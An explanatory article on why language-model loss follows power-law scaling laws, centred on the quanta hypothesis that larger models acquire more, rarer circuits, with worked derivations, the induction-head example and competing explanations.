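# Why models might acquire new circuits as they scale, and how this could produce scaling laws

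## Scaling laws, circuits, and the puzzle that joins them

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that a neural network's error falls as a power of the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or the number of training steps. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, whose average error has followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. Nobody has settled why, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), which reviews the measurements to date, concludes that the reason "remains unclear".

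Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have found small working parts called circuits, some of which form quite suddenly during training. One proposed explanation for the smooth scaling curve is that scaling may add circuits, each useful on fewer examples than the last, and that the curve is the sum of their contributions.

### The loss curve

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model's only task is to assign a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next in a text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if $p$ is 1, 0.69 nats if $p$ is one half, and 4.6 nats if $p$ is one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss is the average over many tokens, and the test loss is that average on text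 held back from training. Every token has equal weight in the average, so the "York" after "New" counts as much as the last digit of a long sum.

The usual form of a scaling law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as its basic definition, is

$$L(x) = L_{\text{floor}} + C\,x^{-\alpha_x}$$

Here $x$ is the resource, $C$ is a constant and $\alpha_x$ is the scaling exponent. Researchers fit the constants to measured losses. The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. Several words could follow "she opened the", and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the floor in a widely used 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues as the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the entropy of the text. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(L - L_{\text{floor}}) =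 \ln C - \alpha_x \ln x$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha_x$, so each tenfold increase in the resource removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made these laws famous with the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers), on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With ample data and training near convergence, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with an exponent $\alpha_N$ of about 0.076. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one large model on subsets of different sizes, ending each run when the test loss stopped improving, and found an exponent $\alpha_D$ of about 0.095.

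These exponents are very small. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a cut of about 16%, and doubling them cuts it by about 5%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.076}$, or roughly 9,000, times as many parameters if only parameters are increased, and about 1,500 times as much data if only data is. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted gives a loss of 3.37 nats at ten million parameters, 2.83 at a hundred million and 2.38 at a billion. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as many parameters as the first but reduces the loss by less, 0.45 nats against 0.54. A theory of scaling therefore has to produce a power law with a small exponent.

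The 2020 fits that gave the exponent 0.076 have no floor term. Kaplan and colleagues wrote $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, with $N_c$ a fitted constant, while acknowledging that the loss must have a floor above zero, which their models showed no sign of approaching. The exponent is therefore the slope of the whole loss, and reading it as the slope of the reducible loss is an approximation. This matters for theories that have to match it, because subtracting a floor makes the slope steeper. With an illustrative floor of 1 nat, the three losses above become 2.37, 1.83 and 1.38, and the exponent becomes 0.11 to 0.12.

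For training steps $S$, adjusted for batch size, the same authors fitted the loss with a sum of two terms, $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (S_c/S)^{\alpha_S}$, with $\alpha_S$ about 0.76. This is ten times the exponent for parameters, but it describes how quickly a model of fixed size approaches its own lowest loss, which the parameter term gives. The fit is poor very early in training. Slopes also differ between experimental regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

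### A circuit at work: the induction head

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this passage is in French." Networks often represent a feature as a direction in their activations, which are the lists of numbers they compute as they process a text. A circuit is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which studied image networks and described circuits as features joined by the network's weights.

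The best-studied circuit in language models continues repeated sequences. Suppose a story has mentioned the Dursleys, and the model splits their name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" appears again, a good guess for the next token is "urs", and the circuit predicts it using two attention heads. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match.

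1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position just after it. The position of the first "urs" now carries a record that "D" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head proper, starts from the current "D" and picks out positions whose record matches: those that came just after an earlier "D". It finds "urs".
3. The induction head copies that token forward and so raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

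Induction takes two layers because an attention head can compare only what is already stored at each position, and the identity of the preceding token is not stored there until an earlier head has copied it. Induction also works for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as any head that, on a repeated string of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes it more likely to be predicted next. A memorised table of which words tend to follow which would be useless on such a string.

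They then followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which roughly indicates how well it uses what it has read. In models with more than one layer, the gap was under 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For the large models, that window is 1–2% of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models didn't form induction heads, and their loss curves had no bump.

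Coincidence in time proves little by itself, but Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and its predecessor, which let one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it sooner. Deleting the induction heads from small models that lacked the usual feed-forward layers removed almost all of their ability to use earlier text. The evidence is weaker for large models because the researchers had only about fifteen snapshots of each training run and did no deletions, so other circuits may have formed in the same window and contributed to the improvement.

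The three-step story also doesn't capture everything these heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it in two-layer models, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced the first head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, and this recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the head. A similar idealisation of the induction head recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%. Real circuits don't have sharp boundaries, which will matter when counting them.

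One further measurement bears directly on scaling. The 0.4-nat gap is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are better at every position in the text, but most of their advantage is already there within the first ten tokens, where there is little to repeat. So, on the face of it, once induction heads exist, more scale improves prediction mainly by other means. (The inference is not airtight. A large model starts from a lower loss, and the same 0.4 nats may be harder to win from there.)

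### Abrupt parts, smooth whole

A circuit can go from absent to working in a small fraction of a training run, and abilities such as arithmetic have seemed to appear just as suddenly with scale, though how far that suddenness is real remains in dispute. The puzzle is that the average loss still falls smoothly, following a power law. The induction head is an exception whose effect is visible on the loss curve, because it helps on so many tokens at once. Olsson and colleagues point out that most abilities people care about, including arithmetic, would have effects too small to see there.

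The same exception also appears in the scaling data. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted the best loss for a given amount of computation, the curve had a conspicuous lump at the transition from one-layer to two-layer networks, and they left the one-layer networks out of their fits. Two years later, Olsson and colleagues suggested that the lump arises because one-layer models cannot form induction heads, which would mean that a single missing circuit was enough to distort the curve. They considered this explanation plausible but did not test it.

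Enough small drops in loss, occurring at different model sizes, add up to a curve that looks smooth. For that curve to be a power law, each tenfold increase in parameters, from the smallest models to the largest, must remove the same 16% of the remaining loss. This requires a particular pattern in how large the drops are and where they occur, and something must set that pattern.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed in 2022 that the steps are nonetheless real, and that a large model's loss curve is the sum of many tiny phase changes, each one a circuit forming. Each half of the induction circuit is nearly useless without the other, so training at first reinforces both only weakly. As one half develops, the other becomes more useful, so training reinforces both more strongly and the circuit finishes forming quickly. Nanda expected the same of any circuit whose parts depend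 on one another. Circuits of different complexity and importance would form at different times, and scaling laws might then follow from the statistics of all the circuits together.

The evidence came from toy tasks. A one-layer transformer learning to add five-digit numbers has a slightly bumpy loss curve, and when Nanda separated the loss by digit of the answer, each of the six digits showed its own sudden drop. In another task, the model had to learn ten rules of equal difficulty. Each rule again had its own drop, but all ten drops came at about the same time, and the total loss curve looked less bumpy. Both tasks were designed to divide into separate parts. It is uncertain whether ordinary text also does, and Nanda labelled the extension to large models as speculation. A network's performance can also change suddenly while the circuit behind it develops gradually. In a small network trained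 on addition modulo 113 (where sums wrap around like hours on a 113-hour clock), performance on unseen sums jumped after roughly 9,000 passes through the data, but the circuit responsible had been growing steadily for thousands of passes before that.

Earlier the same year, Olsson and colleagues had asked for a theory connecting scaling laws to circuits. They compared scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates pressure to temperature without reference to molecules, and the study of circuits to the physics of single particles. Statistical physics connects the two by deriving the large-scale laws from the small-scale ones. Machine learning had no equivalent, but they proposed the induction-head transition as the first connection they knew of. That connection concerns only one bump in the loss curve, however, and the power law on either side of the bump remains unexplained.

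The idea that models learn common patterns before rare ones has since become familiar. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a blog post from August 2026, describes pretraining as learning basic, frequent correlations first and then rarer, more complex ones. This appealing intuition does not require circuits, since a network that gradually refined one large approximation might also get the common cases right first.

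Researchers have proposed three answers. The first is that larger models add circuits. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which small discrete jumps average out to smooth laws. The second is gradual refinement, in which a network approximates a function over the space of likely inputs, and more parameters or data make the approximation finer. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* treats these two answers as regimes of a single model of data. In the first regime the data break up into discrete subtasks, and in the second a single continuous surface dominates. The third answer is that larger models have less interference between features. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to this interference. A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions,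 so their directions overlap, and a wider model has more room to keep them apart. Since Liu's claim concerns only part of the loss, the three answers need not exclude one another.

The three theories can be tested by looking at the loss on individual tokens, the circuits in larger models, and the measured scaling exponents. If scaling adds circuits, the loss on particular tokens should drop suddenly, at different scales for different tokens, even though the average falls smoothly. Refinement or reduced interference could instead lower the loss gradually on almost every token. The added-circuits theory also requires larger models to contain circuits that smaller ones lack, whereas under the other two, a larger model could run much the same computations with greater precision or less noise. Finally, the exponent that each theory must match to measurements depends on a different quantity, which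 is how quickly the usefulness of successive circuits falls off for added circuits, the geometry of the data for refinement, and the width of the network for reduced interference.

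## The case that scaling adds circuits

A theory that scaling adds circuits has to specify which circuits come first and how much each one improves prediction. Michaud and colleagues developed such a theory. They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they called quanta after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy does. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. It is roughly a circuit, identified by what it contributes to prediction. A model needs addition to continue "2534 + 7261 =" and some physics to continue a conversation between two physicists. The processes that produce text involve many such computations, so a model that predicts text well has to contain many of them.

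### Three hypotheses

The theory, which Michaud and colleagues call the quantization hypothesis, has three parts:

1. Discreteness: many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, each of which a network either has learned or has not. The loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Order: some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Scaling up takes the network further down the same list.
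3. Power-law use: the share of predictions that the $k$-th quantum improves, its use frequency $p_k$, is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for some $\alpha > 0$.

The ordering hypothesis is a strong claim. If every network learns quanta in the same order, then the number of quanta a network has learned, $n$, determines which ones it has. Two networks with the same loss then have the same quanta, and a large network has all the quanta of a small one plus some more. Training method, architecture and luck matter only through their effect on $n$.

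### From use frequencies to a power law

The derivation needs one simplification, which is that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. Suppose that the average loss on the predictions that need a given quantum is $b$ before the network learns it and $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for all quanta. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta has the loss

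$$L_n = a\sum_{k \le n} p_k + b\sum_{k > n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The second step uses the fact that the frequencies add up to 1. The floor is therefore $a$, and the reducible loss is proportional to the total use frequency of the quanta that the network still lacks. To find that total, replace the sum with an integral:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

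Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Summing the tail reduces the exponent from $\alpha+1$ to $\alpha$, so the reducible loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the second quantum is a quarter as useful as the first and the third a ninth. The first covers 61% of all uses, and the first hundred together cover nearly all of them. Language requires a much smaller $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues evaluated Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. Across the six smallest models they tested, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh and largest model because it did not fit the line. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, this exponent equals $\alpha$. The table gives the share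 of uses that remain uncovered after $n$ quanta, which is also the share of the original reducible loss that remains.

| Quanta learned | Uncovered if α = 1 | Uncovered if α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

Halving the reducible loss takes twice as many quanta if $\alpha = 1$, but about 4,200 times as many ($2^{1/0.083}$) if $\alpha = 0.083$. On this theory, language models improve slowly because most of what they have left to learn is an enormous number of skills that almost never come up.

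The same formula explains why the curve looks smooth. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, learning one more removes about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining reducible loss. For the thousandth quantum of language, that is less than one part in ten thousand, which is too small to see on a plot. Learning the quanta between rank $n$ and rank $10n$ removes the same 17% of the remaining loss for any $n$, as a power law requires.

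### Quanta that save different amounts

Real skills surely differ in how much they reduce the loss each time the model uses them. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues try two alternatives to the fixed reduction $b - a$. In one, each quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor $C$. Each use then reduces the loss by $\ln C$, however rare the token is, and the power law still holds exactly.

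The other alternative makes rare quanta more valuable. Suppose a model without the quantum can only guess from the token's overall frequency, while a model with it predicts the token with certainty. The quantum then lowers the loss by $-\ln p_k$ each time it is used. This reduction grows with rank, and the reducible loss takes the form $n^{-\alpha}(A + B\ln n)$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Michaud and colleagues treat the logarithm as a small correction that can be ignored when $n$ is very large.

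That is too generous for an $\alpha$ as small as the one for language, because the slope of the curve approaches $\alpha$ extremely slowly as $n$ grows. With $\alpha = 0.083$, their formula gives a slope of about 0.036 after a thousand quanta and 0.048 after a million, which is only a little over half of $\alpha$. To produce the measured slope of 0.083 at a million quanta, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.125. The curve would still look nearly straight on a logarithmic plot, so the theory's main prediction holds up. But estimating $\alpha$ from a loss curve requires an assumption about how much each quantum reduces the loss.

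The loss depends on the frequency of use multiplied by the saving per use. If the saving per use fell with rank as $k^{-\gamma}$, for instance, the exponent of the loss would be $\alpha + \gamma$, and use frequencies alone would no longer determine it.

### Hutter's model, where one sighting is enough

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived a power law from a similar idea, though only for how error falls with the amount of data. He wanted the simplest model that could produce one. Each example in the model contains one feature, drawn at random from an infinite list, that determines the right answer. The learner stores each feature it sees along with the answer. It gets an example right if it has seen the feature before, and otherwise makes an error.

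After $D$ examples, the learner has missed a feature of frequency $p_k$ with probability $(1-p_k)^D$, and that feature comes up next with probability $p_k$. The expected error is therefore

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^D$$

The table almost certainly includes features much more common than $1/D$ and omits much rarer ones. If $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the boundary between them lies at a rank proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The sum of the frequencies beyond that rank is proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, so the error falls as a power of the data with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.091 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

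Hutter also worked out the learning curves for other frequency distributions. With $m$ equally common features, the error falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-D/m}$. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error again follows a power law, but with an exponent of 1, much larger than the exponents Kaplan and colleagues measured for language. In this model, a small exponent requires a long tail of rare features. Hutter then applied the model to the word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book. The learning curve for any task of classifying those words is close to a power law over a middle range, but the error falls exponentially once the learner has seen nearly all of the text's finite vocabulary.

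Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, since a table cannot generalise to a feature it has never seen, but he still believed that it captured a true reason for scaling with data. Michaud and colleagues added network size, which Hutter's model lacks. In their version, a network learns a quantum only after training on $\tau$ examples that use it, rather than after just one.

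The threshold matters because chance plays a large part in when a rare thing first appears. Suppose one quantum is twice as common as another. If the network needs only one example to learn each, it learns the rarer one first a third of the time. If it needs ten examples of each, this falls to about 6%, and with a hundred, to less than one in a million. A high threshold therefore turns a loose tendency to learn common quanta first into nearly the strict order that the ordering hypothesis requires.

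A higher threshold also makes separate training runs agree more closely. With a threshold of one, the total number of examples a learner sees before it learns a given quantum varies from run to run by about as much as its average, so a fairly common quantum can be missing through bad luck and add noticeably to the loss. With a threshold of $\tau$, the relative variation shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, or 10% for a threshold of a hundred. Only quanta near the boundary between learned and unlearned are then in doubt, and each of those adds little to the loss. The scaling exponent does not change. A real network presumably needs more than one example to learn most skills, so a higher threshold is also more realistic, but Michaud and colleagues did not derive its value from how networks train.

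### Where the power law might come from

Neither model explains why frequencies follow a power law. If all quanta were equally useful, the reducible loss would fall in a straight line to zero as a network learned them. If use frequencies fell exponentially with rank, the loss would fall exponentially with the number of quanta learned. The loss follows a power law in these models because the frequencies are assumed to follow one, and that assumption needs independent support.

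Zipf's law is an obvious candidate for the source of these use frequencies. It says that the $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. With $\alpha = 0.083$, use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.083}$, which is almost the same. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves that such a law leads to neural scaling under broad assumptions. He illustrates the proof with an artificial language in which every token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true. A fact is unpredictable the first time it comes up and fully predictable after that. If the facts come up with Zipfian frequencies, new ones appear at a steadily falling rate. A learner that has read more text has met more of the facts, and its loss falls as a power of the amount read. Dębowski points out that Hutter's model and the quanta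 model both describe this language.

This moves the question back to Zipf's law, which, as Dębowski notes, has no single accepted explanation. One proposed explanation doesn't depend on what words mean. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of any one of them by 27. The frequency of the monkey's words therefore falls with rank roughly as $k^{-\ln 27/\ln 26}$, or about $k^{-1.01}$. The exponent is just above 1, as the quanta theory needs, simply because 27 is slightly larger than 26.

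*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) proposes a similar trade-off for quanta. A few routines, such as recognising a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere. A network can combine these into more specialised skills, and those into still more specialised ones, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a loop. Each level has more skills than the last, but each skill is used less. If the total number of quanta triples with each level and the use of each falls by a factor of about 3.3, the result is a power law with $\alpha = 0.083$. The growth and the decline can each take any form, as long as they keep this relation to each other. Minniti and colleagues assume this relation and imposed it on the synthetic data in their scaling experiments, so nobody yet knows whether language has it.

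A third possible source is percolation theory, which studies how randomly connected points form clusters. At a critical density of connections, clusters of all sizes appear, and their sizes follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models natural datasets this way and treats the clusters as quanta. This explanation comes closest to deriving the use frequencies from first principles, but it depends on real data being structured like a percolating system.

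Two other results suggest that a power law in the data may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a power law in the loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Every point had a similar number of links, so nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still did, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and a power law fitted the results much better than an exponential.

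The quanta model alone has trouble explaining this, because all the links are about equally common, and for equally common features Hutter's table gives an exponential rather than a power law. Part of the explanation may be that each step of a random walk is random, so a learner has to estimate probabilities rather than memorise a right answer, and its estimates improve a little with every example. Hutter showed that this kind of noise adds a term to the loss that falls as $1/D$, and Barkeshli and colleagues found the same rate for a learner that just counts how often each step occurs. The measured exponent is below 1, so better probability estimates can't fully explain the result. Even so, the quanta model leaves out this gradual kind of learning, because it treats each quantum as either learned or not.

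*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) bears more directly on language. It uses artificial sentences generated from grammars whose rules expand each symbol into a string of others, with Zipfian frequencies for the rules. These frequencies controlled the exponent when the task was to classify sentences, much as in Hutter's model, but for next-token prediction the exponent depended only on the hierarchical structure of the grammar.

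This undermines the simplest version of the explanation, in which Zipf's law for words or rules directly produces the power law in the loss curve. It is weaker evidence against the quanta theory itself, because $p_k$ is how often a skill improves predictions, and the skills most useful for predicting the next token need not correspond one to one with the rules that generated the text. Minniti and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy could itself cause the frequencies with which skills are used to follow a power law. But anyone who defends the theory this way can no longer cite word frequencies as evidence for it.

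### The weak quanta hypothesis and the problem of falsification

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many tiny steps for the gradual improvement that seems typical of language models.

In January 2026 Michaud returned to the theory in an essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, which keeps the same core derivation. According to the summary in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the essay, a model either learns a quantum or does not, and it learns more quanta, in descending order of usefulness, as it scales. But Michaud retreated to a "weak quanta hypothesis" in the essay and admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the theory.

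The loss curve can't show whether skills are discrete, the most distinctive of the three hypotheses, because the power law doesn't depend on it. Suppose that networks learn every skill gradually, so that the skill of rank $k$ begins to improve when $n$ is $k/10$ and is complete only when $n$ is $10k$. Each skill then takes a hundredfold increase in scale to learn. The total loss still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, because learning is spread over the same proportional range at every rank, which changes only the constant in front. The power law depends on the order in which a network learns its skills and on how often it uses them.

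Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reaches a broader version of this conclusion from the study of human learning. Research on debugging, assembly and repair work had produced the formula $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ independently of the work on neural networks. The same curve arises in a simple optimisation problem that involves no skills, where the error is the sum of many components that each shrink smoothly at their own rate. If the rates follow a power law and each component's share of the error is proportional to its rate, the total error falls with the same exponent. Averaging over learners who improve at different speeds can also give a power law. Novikov concludes that we can infer little about a learner's internal structure from the shape of its learning curve, and that it is practically impossible to distinguish these mechanisms using measured curves.

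Individual predictions provide only a weak test of the theory, because it is compatible with almost any result. If the loss on a token drops suddenly as models get larger, the prediction is called monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum, and if the loss declines gradually, the prediction is called polygenic, meaning that it depends on several quanta learned at different scales. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns, though gradual improvement was more common. They noted that even the sudden drops might be noise, since they had only one trained model of each size. Repeating the training with different random seeds could show whether a particular drop is real, but a smooth average across seeds would not rule out quanta too small or too numerous to see.

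A stricter definition helps only in part. Minniti and colleagues count a computation as a quantum only if the model acquires it in a single coordinated change, and they assume that each input either requires it or does not. This makes it clearer what researchers should look for, but it also excludes skills that develop gradually, so finding such a skill does not contradict the definition. It is still an open question how much of what a language model learns fits the definition. Minniti and colleagues tested their method on parity problems and on turning numerals into English words, and they say that the answer remains unclear for complex skills.

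People have used the theory anyway. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* borrows the idea that parameters and data both limit the number of skills a model can learn, and arrives at a formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. Such a formula can be useful for planning a training run even if quanta aren't real.

The hypothesis of power-law use is the easiest of the three to test, because it makes a numerical prediction about something other than the loss. If the exponent for Pythia is 0.083 and every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time the model uses it, then how often the model uses a skill should fall as $k^{-1.083}$, where $k$ is the skill's rank by frequency of use. If rarer skills reduce the loss more per use, as in the logarithmic case, it should fall closer to $k^{-1.125}$. Testing this requires identifying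 a model's skills and counting how often it uses them without reference to the scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt at this by grouping tokens according to how the model predicts them.

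## Why a larger model would learn circuits a smaller one lacks

In the quanta model, the loss depends on $n$, the number of quanta that a network has learned. Engineers control $n$ only indirectly, through the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of training steps. Michaud and colleagues treat each of these as a possible bottleneck, so a network stops acquiring quanta when it runs out of parameters, text or steps, whichever happens first.

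### Room for more circuits

If every quantum takes up $c$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/c$ quanta. Since the reducible loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ with the number of quanta $n$, it falls with network size as $(N/c)^{-\alpha}$, and the exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$, equals $\alpha$. On this account, a network ten times as large contains all the circuits of the smaller one plus nine times as many new ones, each useful less often.

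The assumption that every quantum needs the same capacity is a convenient one. If the capacity a quantum needs grew with its rank $k$ as $k^{\delta}$, the first $n$ quanta would need total capacity proportional to $n^{1+\delta}$, and $\alpha_N$ would fall to $\alpha/(1+\delta)$.

The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that a network never does better by half-learning circuits. Otherwise, a small network might contain crude versions of all the circuits instead of good versions of the most useful ones, and a larger network would only refine them. Suppose one circuit would help on 2% of tokens and another on 1%, and the network has room for only one at full size. If a half-size circuit gives 90% of the benefit, two half-size circuits are worth 90% of 3%, or 2.7%, which is more than the 2% from completing the first. If a half-size circuit gives only 40%, the two are worth 1.2%, and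 the network does better to complete the first and leave out the second. The quanta model assumes the extreme case, in which an incomplete circuit gives no benefit.

The induction circuit fits that case, because each half is nearly useless without the other. A circuit that estimates how favourable a review is, however, might work almost as well at half the size. Language models presumably contain both kinds of circuit.

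The exponent is a poor guide to whether a larger network gains more from adding circuits or from improving existing ones. Suppose that partial circuits are useful, and that giving a circuit $m$ units of capacity reduces the loss from its quantum to a fraction $(1+m)^{-s}$ of the original. If training divides capacity optimally, common quanta get large circuits, rarer ones get small circuits, and quanta beyond some rank get none. The exponent $\alpha_N$ is then the smaller of $\alpha$ and $s$. If $s > \alpha$, the cutoff rank is still proportional to $N$, so a larger network both adds circuits and improves the ones it shares with smaller networks.

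### Enough examples and enough steps

A network may have room for a quantum but too few examples to learn it. If every quantum takes $\tau$ examples to learn, a training set of $D$ examples is enough to learn the quanta for which $Dp_k$ is at least $\tau$. Their number $n$ is proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so $\alpha_D$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, as for Hutter's table. This again assumes that partial learning doesn't help, so a network trained on half the required examples gains nothing from them.

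The examples also have to be different. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* states that training on the same text several times creates no new rare skills.

Training time limits how many circuits a network learns, even with unlimited fresh text. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter according to how much the change would reduce the average loss. A circuit that helps on one token in a million barely affects that average, so gradient descent pushes very weakly towards forming it. If learning a quantum takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$, and the first quantum takes $S_1$ steps, then the $n$-th takes $S_1 n^{\alpha+1}$. In $S$ steps, a network therefore learns $(S/S_1)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and $\alpha_S$ is also $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

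This derivation assumes that quanta are equally hard to learn apart from differences in frequency, and that a network learns them in parallel without one slowing another. The proportionality to $1/p_k$ is also uncertain, because Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which may partly compensate for the small gradients from rare quanta.

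The table uses $\alpha = 0.083$, the value that the exponent for the Pythia models would imply.

| Scarce resource | Quanta learned | Exponent | Increase that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $N/c$ | $\alpha$ = 0.083 | about 4,200 times |
| Training examples | proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ = 0.077 | about 8,500 times |
| Training steps | $(S/S_1)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ = 0.077 | about 8,500 times |

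Data and training steps have a smaller exponent than parameters because the added quanta come up less often, so a model needs more data and more steps to learn each one. Doubling the number of quanta takes twice the parameters but 2.1 times the data.

The actual $n$ is the smallest of the three numbers. Taken literally, this means enlarging a network that lacks data would not help. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is too rigid, since larger networks also learn more from each example, and engineers can use more parameters to make up for less data, or the reverse.

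### Computations that do not fit

Some computations do not fit a given architecture, so the assumption behind all three limits, that a network could learn any quantum with enough resources, does not always hold. Following a ball under a row of cups through a long series of swaps requires updating a record of where the ball is after every swap. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it fails when the series is long enough. A recurrent network can keep such a record because it carries a memory from token to token. But that memory has a fixed size, so the network has trouble retrieving one item from a long list, which a transformer does easily.

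In his 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud considered what such gaps would do to a scaling law. Suppose a network can never learn one quantum in every $M$, say those at ranks $M$, $2M$, $3M$ and so on. Their total use frequency is

$$\sum_{j} p_{Mj} = \frac{M^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\sum_{j} j^{-(\alpha+1)} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

because the last sum is $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ itself. The floor rises by this fraction of $b-a$, the loss that each use of a learned quantum saves. With $M = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.083$, that is about 8% of the loss that a network with every quantum could remove. The quanta that the network has still to learn are a fraction $1 - 1/M$ of those beyond the rank it has reached. Their total use frequency still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the curve keeps its exponent and levels off higher.

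A fitted loss floor would then include both the unpredictability of text and the loss from skills the architecture cannot acquire, and the loss curve alone would not show how much each contributes. The exponent would stay the same only if the missing quanta were spread evenly across common and rare ones. If they were concentrated among the rare ones, the exponent would change too.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a more flexible version of this idea to the quanta model. Each quantum is inexpressible in a given architecture with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of its frequency. A network can still approximate an inexpressible quantum, perhaps with a large lookup table for the most common inputs, but this may take more parameters ($c'$ instead of $c$), more examples ($\tau'$ instead of $\tau$), or both, and may reduce the loss by less. The average number of parameters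 per quantum becomes $c + \varepsilon(c'-c)$, so a network of a given size learns fewer quanta, but the scaling exponents for parameters and data stay the same.

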